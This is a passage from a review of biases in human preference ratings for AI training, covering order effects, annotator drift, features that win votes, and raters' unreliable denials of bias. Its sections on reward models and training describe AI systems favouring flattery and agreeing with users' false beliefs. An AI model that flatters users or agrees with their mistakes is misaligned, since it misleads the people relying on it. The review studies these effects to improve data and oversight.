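| Coherence agreement, separate screens | 0.15 | 0.73 |

The anchor raised average scores by 14 points on one screen and by about 8 on separate screens. It also increased agreement in three of the four comparisons. Bias can therefore increase agreement, in this case by pulling scores towards 100.

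Some of the extra agreement may be legitimate, because workers who can type any number need a common unit, and a sample reply scored at 100 gives them one. The study had no independent measure of how good the replies were, so it can't show which group's scores were more accurate. It also can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the sample reply, because the workers always saw them together.

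### From one item to the next

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for carry-over between consecutive items in existing datasets. They used a regression of this form:

score = b₀ + b₁ × previous score + b₂ × quality + error

If raters judge each item only on its merits, b₁ is zero. A positive b₁ indicates assimilation, and a negative one indicates contrast.

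In one dataset, workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well machine translations by 2013 systems kept the meaning of Spanish news. At least 15 workers rated each batch of 100 sentences. Among reliable workers, b₁ was 0.030, so a translation scored about 0.6 points higher if the one before it had scored 20 points higher. Among workers whose ratings failed the quality checks, b₁ was 0.192, or nearly 4 points for the same difference.

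For reliable workers, the effect faded during the batch, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people were still working out how to use the scale at the start. If so, a short practice round might help. The effect did not fade for the rejected workers.

The researchers also found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring item than after a low-scoring one. This comparison doesn't adjust for the translations' own quality, so part of the gap may come from which sentences happened to follow which. The regression does adjust for quality, and its coefficient implies a gap of only about 0.07. But that figure may be too low, because the regression's measure of quality is the average score from workers who all saw the sentences in the same order, and that average includes any shift they shared.

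Carry-over went the other way in two tasks with yes-or-no labels, where reliable workers tended to avoid repeating a label. In the first task, workers decided which of two events happened first, and in the second, whether one sentence followed from another. In the first task, b₁ was −0.567 on the log-odds scale, so a worker who chose a label 50% of the time after choosing the other one would choose it only 36% of the time after choosing that same label. In the second task, the figure would be 46%.

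Contrast could explain this pattern, but so could the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after one outcome the other becomes more likely. A rater who expects about half the answers to be "yes" may hesitate to answer "yes" three times in a row. Mathur and colleagues cite Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), who found signs of the fallacy in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

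In a fourth dataset, where workers rated the emotions in news headlines, reliable workers showed no significant carry-over. They gave six other ratings between one score for anger and the next, which may have weakened the influence of the earlier score. The dataset may also have been too small for an effect to show.

Raters sometimes notice contrast effects in their own scoring. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started to look for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts as more objective. The study didn't measure this effect.

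### Earlier questions about the same text

An earlier question can also affect the answer to a later one. Kern and colleagues, whose hate speech experiment appears in an earlier section, describe a study by Beck and colleagues (2022). Annotators in that study labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first for each tweet, but 39.3% when asked about offensive language first. Someone who has already called a tweet offensive may feel less need to call it hateful too.

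Kern and colleagues found a much smaller difference in their own experiment, 29.6% compared with 28.2%. The order still seemed to affect a language model trained on the labels. They measured its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding hate speech and recognising its absence. This was 0.704 when the annotators had answered the hate speech question first, and 0.681 when they had answered it second.

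Kern and colleagues also tested models on labels from annotators who answered one question for every item in their batch before starting the other. Models trained to detect offensive language did worse at predicting the labels when annotators had answered the offensive language question second. Fatigue could explain this, as they suggest, but they found no similar pattern for hate speech.

### Long stretches of work

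Raters' scores can change slowly over days or weeks, in addition to any carry-over from one item to the next. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. After a training round, the students labeled seven batches of about 500 tweets between March and May.

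The researchers checked whether the students had begun to label without much thought by measuring runs, or unbroken sequences of the same label. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students. Agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over the seven batches.

Longer runs are consistent with fatigue or assimilation, but they can also occur by chance. If successive labels are independent, the average run is

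1 / (1 − probability that two labels in a row match)

With the label shares in the finished dataset, that probability is about 0.38, which gives an average run of 1.6. If the tweets were split evenly between two labels, the average would be 2. A change in the mix of tweets could therefore lengthen the runs even if the students read every tweet carefully.

The fall in agreement has other possible causes. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, but 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The students spread their work over more days in the later batches, which overlapped with university deadlines. They may have been under more pressure or applied different standards on different days, and those who worked at the same time may have talked to each other. Speed doesn't explain the fall well, because the students sped up most between the first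 two batches, while agreement remained stable.

Hidden repeats test for drift more directly. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two of the authors labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying, legitimate or unsure. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch 40 early items reappeared later without warning.

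One annotator gave the same label both times in 61 of 80 cases and the other in 67. The first annotator switched to the label "annoying" three times and away from it four times, while the second switched to it twice and never away. This suggests little drift within a batch, although so few cases would reveal only a large change.

The annotators' standards seem to have changed more between sessions than within them. The second annotator found 5.6% of the phrases from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no clear trend within either batch. The first annotator's rate for 2026 papers stayed at about 11.5% across the two batches but rose to 17.9% in a separate set labelled later. Some of these changes may be due to differences between the samples of phrases. The annotators knew the study's hypothesis, so their sensitivity to the phrases may not be typical of paid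 raters.

### Choices between AI answers

Most of these studies concern labels for human-written text. In the chatbot and translation studies, people rated system outputs, but they scored each output separately and the systems were old. None of these studies measured order effects in choices between two answers from a modern language model.

Direct measurements of whether earlier items change later scores are hard to find. Chen, Zheng and Zhu include one in their Arena study, where they found that voters were no harsher after a contest between strong models. But those voters were visitors to a public website, so the result provides little evidence about fatigue among paid annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to audit preference data for changes in a rater's state during annotation. They treat such changes as a possibility to investigate, separate from the better-documented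 differences between raters.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers and judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Weaker preferences were less consistent, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "much better". Order, mood or noise could explain the changed choices, so the result doesn't measure an order effect, but a study of order effects would have to account for this inconsistency.

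Choices should be less affected than scores by some kinds of contrast with earlier items. If an excellent earlier pair makes a rater equally strict with both answers in the next pair, the rater's preference won't change. But a tired rater may choose more randomly, or start clicking the same side, which adds a position effect (covered in the next section).

Developers could measure these effects with the random orders and hidden repeats described in an earlier section. They would also have to ask raters for scores to detect whether raters become equally stricter about both answers.

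### What random order does

Shuffling the items keeps comparisons between systems fair on average. Mathur and colleagues point out that without shuffling, someone could lower a system's score by always placing its output after a bad one. They expected item order to have little effect on the ranking of translation systems in their own data, because the systems appeared in random order and each had many sentences.

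But in their data, every worker rated the translations in a batch in the same random order, so a translation that followed a good one did so for everyone. The score gap between translations that followed high-scoring items and those that followed low-scoring items was 0.18 standard deviations, and averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced it only to 0.12. The remaining gap could include real differences in quality as well as the shift that all the workers shared.

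Giving each rater a separate random order reduces the effect of earlier answers on average scores. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 points for each point the previous answer is above average, and falls by 0.1 for each point below. If an answer always follows one that is 20 points above average, all 15 raters score it 2 points too high, so its average is also 2 points too high. If each rater has a different order, some shifts are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel in the average. If the previous answers' quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical shift is 2 points in a single score but only about 0.5 in the average of 15.

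Randomizing the order of answers therefore turns a systematic error in an answer's average into noise, but doesn't remove the error from individual scores. If a dataset has only one rating per answer, a model trained on many ratings can still learn the overall pattern, because the errors don't consistently favour any kind of answer. But someone who examines a single low score can't tell whether the answer was poor or was marked down because it followed an excellent one.

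Shuffling also doesn't prevent the overall level of the scores from drifting. Comparisons within a batch remain fair, but comparisons between batches may not be. In the study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, the second annotator's scores would have made the phrases in the second batch look almost twice as annoying as those in the first.

Randomizing the order also doesn't change the mix of items. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite Levari and colleagues (2018), who found that when examples of a category become rare, people start to include cases they would previously have left out. A rater who sees mostly good answers might likewise start to mark down small faults, whatever order the answers come in. A developer comparing an old system with a new one should therefore put both systems' answers in the same batch.

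## Which features of an answer win votes apart from its quality?

Apart from its quality, an answer can win votes through features such as length, tone or formatting, or through its place on the screen. Checking whether an answer is correct takes effort, but anyone can see at a glance that it is long, confident or neatly laid out. Hosking and colleagues note that annotators look for shortcuts, so they may treat these visible features as signs of correctness.

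When the winning answers in a dataset are longer than the losing ones, raters may like length itself, or the longer answers may say more. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Because rewriting can itself change an answer's style, the model then rewrote the exaggerated version back into a plain one, and the researchers compared the two rewritten versions. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, collecting three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and taking the majority view.

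### Length

Singhal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that length correlated with people's choices in preference datasets. Hosking and colleagues plotted quality scores against length and found that annotators preferred longer answers until the answers began to repeat themselves. Neither result shows that length itself wins votes, because the details that make an answer longer can also make it more useful, as quantities and cooking times do in a recipe.

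In the rewriting experiment, the longer version mostly said the same thing in more words. People preferred it in only 33.7% of pairs, so padding lost votes. The experiment had 100 pairs, so the true share could be from about 24% to 43%, but it is very unlikely to be above half.

This suggests that much of the advantage of long answers in ordinary datasets comes from their content, but it doesn't rule out that length alone sometimes fools raters. The questions were single sentences, for which a short answer may often be enough. Padding is also easier to notice when two answers have nearly the same content, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature may have made it more obvious to their annotators.

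### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to vary the tone and complexity of answers from five language models of the time. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. For one set of answers, the researchers told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and for a second, authoritative and persuasive. For a third set they asked for short words suitable for a child, and for a fourth, long words and technical terms. A fifth set had no such instruction.

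The experiment used 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality, another checked them for errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The annotators never saw the instructions, and the third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers also checked a sample for errors themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

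| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 16.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 19.9 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 14.3 |

Crowdworkers missed errors in every condition, although they were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They missed far more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They found errors in about one-eleventh as many assertive answers as the researchers did, and in more than half as many cautious answers.

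Besides changing the tone, the instructions tended to make cautious answers shorter, with fewer factual claims, which may be why the researchers found fewer errors in them. Crowdworkers, however, reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, which the differences in length and number of claims can't explain. They seem to have been more suspicious of answers that sounded unsure, even though those answers were probably more accurate.

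The researchers had about 60 answers for each instruction before they removed the refusals, too few to establish that assertive answers contained more errors than ordinary ones. They were also testing their own hypothesis, and acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

Complex language had a weaker effect. Crowdworkers found errors at nearly the same rate in simple and complex answers. The researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones, but that difference could be due to chance. Assertive and complex answers got slightly higher quality scores, and cautious answers got the lowest. Across all the answers, the correlation with quality scores was 0.68 for assertiveness and 0.53 for complexity. These correlations alone don't show whether a confident tone makes an answer seem better or a good answer seems more confident.

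Raters may form an overall impression first and judge the details to match. To test this, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different request. Annotators marked these answers as having more factual errors and contradictions, even though being irrelevant doesn't make an answer factually wrong or self-contradictory.

The order of the questions may also affect the overall score. The crowdworkers who looked for errors gave an overall score afterwards, and their scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than did the scores of people who had never seen the list of error types. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect, meaning the list drew attention to faults that people would otherwise have given less weight. Part of the difference may instead arise because the first group supplied both the error marks and the scores, so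 a harsh annotator would have given more error marks and lower scores even without priming.

The study also found preliminary evidence that training on preferences makes models sound more confident. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores without this kind of reinforcement learning, sounded less assertive than expected for its quality. But the models also differed in size, data and developer. A better test would compare copies of the same model trained with and without RLHF.

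A confident tone is a merit when the answer is well supported, since expressing doubt about an established fact doesn't help the reader. It becomes a problem when raters rely on it instead of checking the answer.

### Formatting

Lists and headings are the clearest example of features that people like for their own sake. In the rewriting experiment, reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

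Larger datasets show the same pattern. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) estimated how features of an answer changed its chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant. On Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised that chance by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 percentage points.

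Good formatting often improves an answer. Someone cooking or repairing a bicycle can follow numbered steps more easily than a block of prose. But a list can break an argument into disconnected claims, and someone who asked for a letter probably doesn't want an outline.

Movva and colleagues let preferences vary by annotator in the Community Alignment dataset and estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to lists. Annotators disagreed more about this than about any other feature in the dataset. A chatbot trained on the majority's choices would give lists to the people who prefer paragraphs as well.

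### Agreement with the user

People may prefer an answer that agrees with them because it is pleasant to read or because it confirms what they already believe. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether they matched the user's beliefs. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when the others stayed the same.

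Sharma and colleagues' model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, almost as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped answers win votes. In a separate test, they found that people usually, but not always, preferred a correction to a convincing answer that confirmed a user's mistake.

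An answer can match the user's beliefs because the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. An AI grader judged each claim and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit approval. Its verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of human labellers in 275 of 299 cases.

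Winning answers tended to be more agreeable than losing ones in all three datasets. The percentage of pairs in which the winner was more agreeable exceeded the percentage in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 on Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. These margins were low because the two answers were often equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and on Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

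The margins also depended on what the user had claimed, as these examples show.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in these datasets is therefore harmless, because the user's claim was valid. Arena's margin for agreeing with invalid moral claims is the exception. Some categories may contain little more than 100 pairs, so chance alone could shift their margins by about 14 points. A larger uncertainty is whether agreement caused the votes, since the more agreeable answers may have differed in other ways.

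When Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated only the flattery, people chose the flattering version about half the time. These annotators were reading replies to opinions that a language model had written, such as the view that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People may like flattery more when it's about them, which could explain why participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, described in an earlier section, gave higher ratings to an AI that approved of their behaviour in a conflict. Those participants were discussing their own lives, and the alternative was an AI that disapproved of them.

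### Position

An answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its quality, so any preference for a position is a bias. Researchers have measured only small position effects in people. In HelpSteer2-Preference, discussed earlier, annotators preferred the second answer 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, but this could also be because the second answers were better.

Most of the 5.1-point gap in Wang and colleagues' data came from close ratings. Annotators called the second answer "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%, a difference of 3.7 points. A weak position effect would produce this pattern, because it would matter most when the answers are about equally good, but a slight difference in quality would produce it too.

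The same annotators also gave each answer a helpfulness score. The second answer scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. Stronger models having written more of the second answers could explain this gap. Position could also have affected the scores, because the annotators could see both answers while scoring.

Even if position explains the whole gap, the second of two equally good answers would get only about 53% of the votes that name a winner. Wang and colleagues contrast this with AI judges, for which earlier work found position biases of 25% to 75%. The two studies of human choices with randomised order, mentioned earlier, found no overall preference for either side.

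### Finding features without a list

Most of these studies tested features that researchers already suspected. Newer methods search a dataset for features that nobody specified in advance. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that compresses a preference dataset into a short set of written principles, which can reveal annotators' biases.

Movva and colleagues use a different method, which works in three steps:

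1. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair.
2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep a description only if it correctly predicts which answers in other pairs have the feature.
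3. A regression estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, adjusting for the difference in word count.

They applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a full reward model did.

The results show that raters in different datasets reward opposite things. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points, and on Reddit, definitive answers gained 8 points. But in PRISM, where people discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted definite opinions lost 8 points and answers that declined to express any opinion lost 14. Flippant jokes won votes on Reddit and Arena but lost them in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes several datasets may therefore be training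 a model on contradictory preferences.

With this method, the researchers also found preferences that few people would have thought to test for. On Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, the losing answer had often correctly refused a toxic request, while the winner had produced unsafe content.

These features correlate with votes but may not have caused them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these votes might still give a lower score to an answer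 that mentions sustainability, even when someone has asked about it.

### How reward models learn these features

A reward model never learns why raters preferred an answer, so it can reward a feature that only happened to accompany what they liked. If thorough answers are usually long, a model can predict many votes from length alone.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, on the rewritten pairs that people had judged. On average, the models scored the padded version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models also scored the vaguer answer higher in about 61% of pairs, and their choices on vagueness differed from the human majority's more often than they matched. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from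 the majority's 39.4% of the time.

AI judges, which developers often use in place of human raters, favored flattery especially strongly. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have since been replaced, chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

The researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the training data to see where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one answer in a pair had a list, it had won 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers argue that training magnifies slight imbalances like these into strong preferences.

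That explanation works for lists and perhaps for jargon, but not for length or vagueness. By the paper's counts, the longer answer won in 44.6% of the pairs and lost in 51.6%. When only one answer was vague, it almost always lost. A model that exaggerated these patterns would score short, specific answers higher. The reward models may have learned to favor long and vague text from their earlier training as language models, or from features that accompany length in some parts of the data. The automatic labels used for the training data may also have measured something slightly different from what the rewritten pairs measured. A developer therefore can't rule out a bias in a reward model by counting features in its training data, and should also test the model on pairs that differ in only one feature.

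### When training amplifies flattery

A reward model's liking for agreement doesn't always make a chatbot more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. They consider questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the chatbot's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. At the ideal end point of training, the share of agreeing answers changes by

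p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of agreeing answers before training, and λ is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in the first section. Each answer gets a weight of exp(reward/λ), so answers with higher rewards count for much more. The average weight is m₁ for agreeing answers, m₀ for correcting answers and Z for all answers. Training increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting answers.

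Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than every correction, and λ is 0.2. Training then raises the share of agreeing answers from 20% to about 40%. If the chatbot had agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would raise the share to 2.7%, because the reward model would have few agreeing answers to score highly.

When the penalty is strong and training changes the chatbot only slightly, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. With a weaker penalty, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 2, so agreeing answers average 0.2. If the penalty's strength, λ, is 1, training makes agreement less common, but if λ is 0.25, the few agreeing answers that score 2 are enough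 to make it more common. A developer could therefore find no problem in a lightly trained version and then create one by weakening the penalty.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to people's votes. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create it. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the votes correctly, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when their log-odds of winning, averaged over these comparisons, are above zero. Agreeing answers can therefore be favored in most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. For example, if an agreeing answer has a 55% chance of winning in each of nine comparisons and a 5% chance in a tenth, the average is slightly below zero, because the log-odds are about 0.2 in each of the nine and −2.9 in the tenth.

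The researchers then measured how often reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, either by suggesting a wrong answer or by challenging the chatbot's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

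In one experiment, a chatbot wrote several answers to each question, and the one with the highest reward was kept. Generating more answers made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user's mistake on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and more likely to correct it on the others. The same reward model can therefore increase sycophancy on some topics and reduce it on others.

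This experiment tests the link between rewards and behaviour, but not the link between human votes and rewards. The mathematics also assumes that the reward model learned from unlimited data.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may favour agreement because they share the user's mistake, but they did not test this. If so, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, since they are then judging their own beliefs. The high margin for invalid moral claims on Arena, where voters write their own questions, fits the idea. But Community Alignment's annotators also started their own conversations, and that dataset had the smallest preference for agreement of the three. The two groups had different instructions and saw different kinds of answers, so a fair test would randomly assign people to rate answers to their own questions or to someone else's.

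Sycophancy can also arise without human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an AI judge. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge's criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without further training. A developer whose chatbot flatters users should therefore check the AI judges and user profiles as well as the human votes.

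## Does a rater's denial of bias tell us anything?

A rater's denial of bias is evidence that the rater is unbiased only if biased raters deny it less often than unbiased ones. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that for many kinds of bias the difference is small. If a developer asked raters whether they favour the first answer on the screen, or score a chatbot more generously when the chatbot itself asks for the rating, most would probably say no, as the Stanford students did after rating their computer tutor.

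### Stockings and a teacher's accent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

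Some of those denials were probably true. Even without a position effect, about a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the right-hand pair, and the result can't show which ones. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

Nisbett and Wilson's *The Halo Effect* (1977) describes another experiment, in which 118 students watched a short interview with a Belgian teacher. Half saw him act warmly and half saw him act coldly. When asked on an eight-point scale how much they would like him, the warm group averaged 5.5 and the cold group 3.2. Most of the warm group also found his appearance appealing, while most of the cold group found it irritating. Another 34 students watched with the sound off and rated his appearance about the same in both versions, so the difference came from what the original 118 had heard him say.

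The researchers asked some of the students whether their liking for the teacher had affected their ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent, and most said it hadn't. They asked others whether those traits had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said the traits had made them like him less, which largely reversed cause and effect. In conversations afterwards, most students stuck to their denials, some of them heatedly.

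A rater could make the same mistake with a chatbot. If a friendly tone makes its answers seem more accurate, the rater may sincerely say that he likes the chatbot because it is accurate.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgement by thinking of something that would plausibly cause it, not by recalling how they made it. These explanations should therefore be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be especially blind to order, position and contrast effects, because an item's place in a row seems an absurd reason for liking it. These are among the effects a developer would most want to ask raters about.

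People can also report an influence that didn't exist. In another of their experiments, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

### Seeing bias in other people

People accept that biases exist but see them mainly in others. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, calling them "effects" or "tendencies", and asked how strongly the students and the average American showed each one. On a nine-point scale, the students rated themselves 5.3 on average and the average American 6.8. A second group of students also thought they were less biased than their own classmates, though by a smaller margin. They did not think they were less prone to procrastination or fear of public speaking,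 which people can easily notice in themselves.

Learning about a bias may not make people recognise it in their own judgements. In another experiment, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70% to 80% of people do this. Only 24% of the 79 accepted that their ratings had been too flattering, while 63% called them accurate and 13% too modest.

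Some of these students were right, because many may really have been better than average. But if half of the 91 were better than average, at least 14 of the 60 who stood by their ratings were mistaken.

Pronin and her co-authors also gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence and told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. After reading about this kind of bias, students in those pairs rated the score's influence on their partner's opinion of the test at 4.3 out of 7 and on their own at 3.6.

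In a later review, Pronin (2007) gives two main reasons for this blind spot, besides the wish to think well of oneself. People look for bias in their own thoughts, although bias tends to work unconsciously. They also believe they see things as they are, so they assume that anyone who disagrees must be biased. If a developer warns raters about position effects, each rater may therefore think the warning applies only to the others.

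### How much weight a denial deserves

Suppose a developer has 1,000 raters, half of them biased, and that 95% of the biased raters and 98% of the unbiased ones deny being biased when asked. With these invented rates, a denial is weak evidence that a rater is unbiased, since it lowers the chance of bias only from 50% to about 49%.

| | Deny bias | Admit bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased raters | 475 | 25 | 500 |
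| Unbiased raters | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Share who are biased | 49% | 71% | 50% |

Before asking, the developer would put the chance that a rater is biased at 50%. A denial lowers it to 49% (475/965) and an admission raises it to 71% (25/35), but only 35 of the 1,000 raters admit bias.

Many denials add up to strong evidence only if biased and unbiased raters deny bias at different rates, and a developer will rarely know those rates precisely enough to tell whether they differ. Suppose 100 raters are either all biased or all unbiased, and each independently denies bias. If biased raters deny it 95% of the time and unbiased raters 98%, the denials lower the probability of bias from 50% to about 4%. If both kinds of rater deny it 95% of the time, the probability stays at 50%.

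Denials become informative when biased raters usually admit their bias. If only 40% of biased raters denied it, compared with 98% of unbiased raters, a denial would lower the probability that a rater was biased from 50% to 29%. To admit bias that often, raters have to notice the influence, remember it, believe that it could have affected them and have no reason to hide it. An admission is informative only if unbiased raters seldom make one, and the students who wrongly blamed the power saw for their ratings show that unbiased raters sometimes do.

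A developer can estimate these rates by creating a bias on purpose. For example, they could show a sample reply marked 100 to a random half of the raters, check that it raises scores, and ask everyone whether anything besides the answers affected their ratings. If both halves say no equally often, their denials are no evidence about this kind of bias.

### Defending the answer one rejected

Raters can even fail to notice that somebody has changed their choice, which psychologists call choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people chose between photographs of faces and then explained their choice. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before the explanation, and people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

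In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the public preference dataset discussed in the last section. After 10 of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked them to justify choosing it. Four of these 10 pages instead showed the rejected answer and told them they had chosen it. None of the pages showed the other answer.

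Participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none of their four. Wu then sorted the justifications by which answer they matched.

| Justification | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Matched the answer the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the rejected answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

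In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, but the page displayed a different one, which called Lucifer himself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate" and repeated the claim about Lucifer's brightness.

People clearly defended the rejected answer in 21% of the swaps. The 34.5% of justifications that matched the original choice are harder to interpret. Wu sees them as a sign of implicit memory, but some people may have written from ordinary memory without rereading the page. Others may have noticed the swap, assumed it was a technical fault and carried on.

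The study counted a detection only when a participant said the answer wasn't theirs, so noticing the swap silently or only criticising the answer counted as a miss. Eleven people objected at least once, and nine more never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. That makes 20 people, or 40%, who showed some awareness, although the questionnaire may have prompted some of the nine to work it out afterwards.

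Language models classified each justification by whether it contained an objection, and two of them gave the same result in every case. This task is easy, so the count of 18 is probably about right. Language models also matched the vaguer justifications to an answer, which takes more judgement. Even after a manual check, a second round of model ratings moved 13 cases to a different category.

The sample is also small. The published 95% interval for missed swaps, 86% to 94%, is based on 200 swaps, but these came from only 50 people, some much more alert than others. If we count people instead of swaps, the share who would miss all four swaps could be anywhere from about 65% to 87%.

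Even if the result is accurate, it doesn't show that preference labels are wrong, because participants chose their labels before the swap. An annotator could choose the better answer every time and still defend the worse one after the two were swapped. The experiment shows that people monitor their own choices poorly and that a written justification is weak evidence of why someone made a choice.

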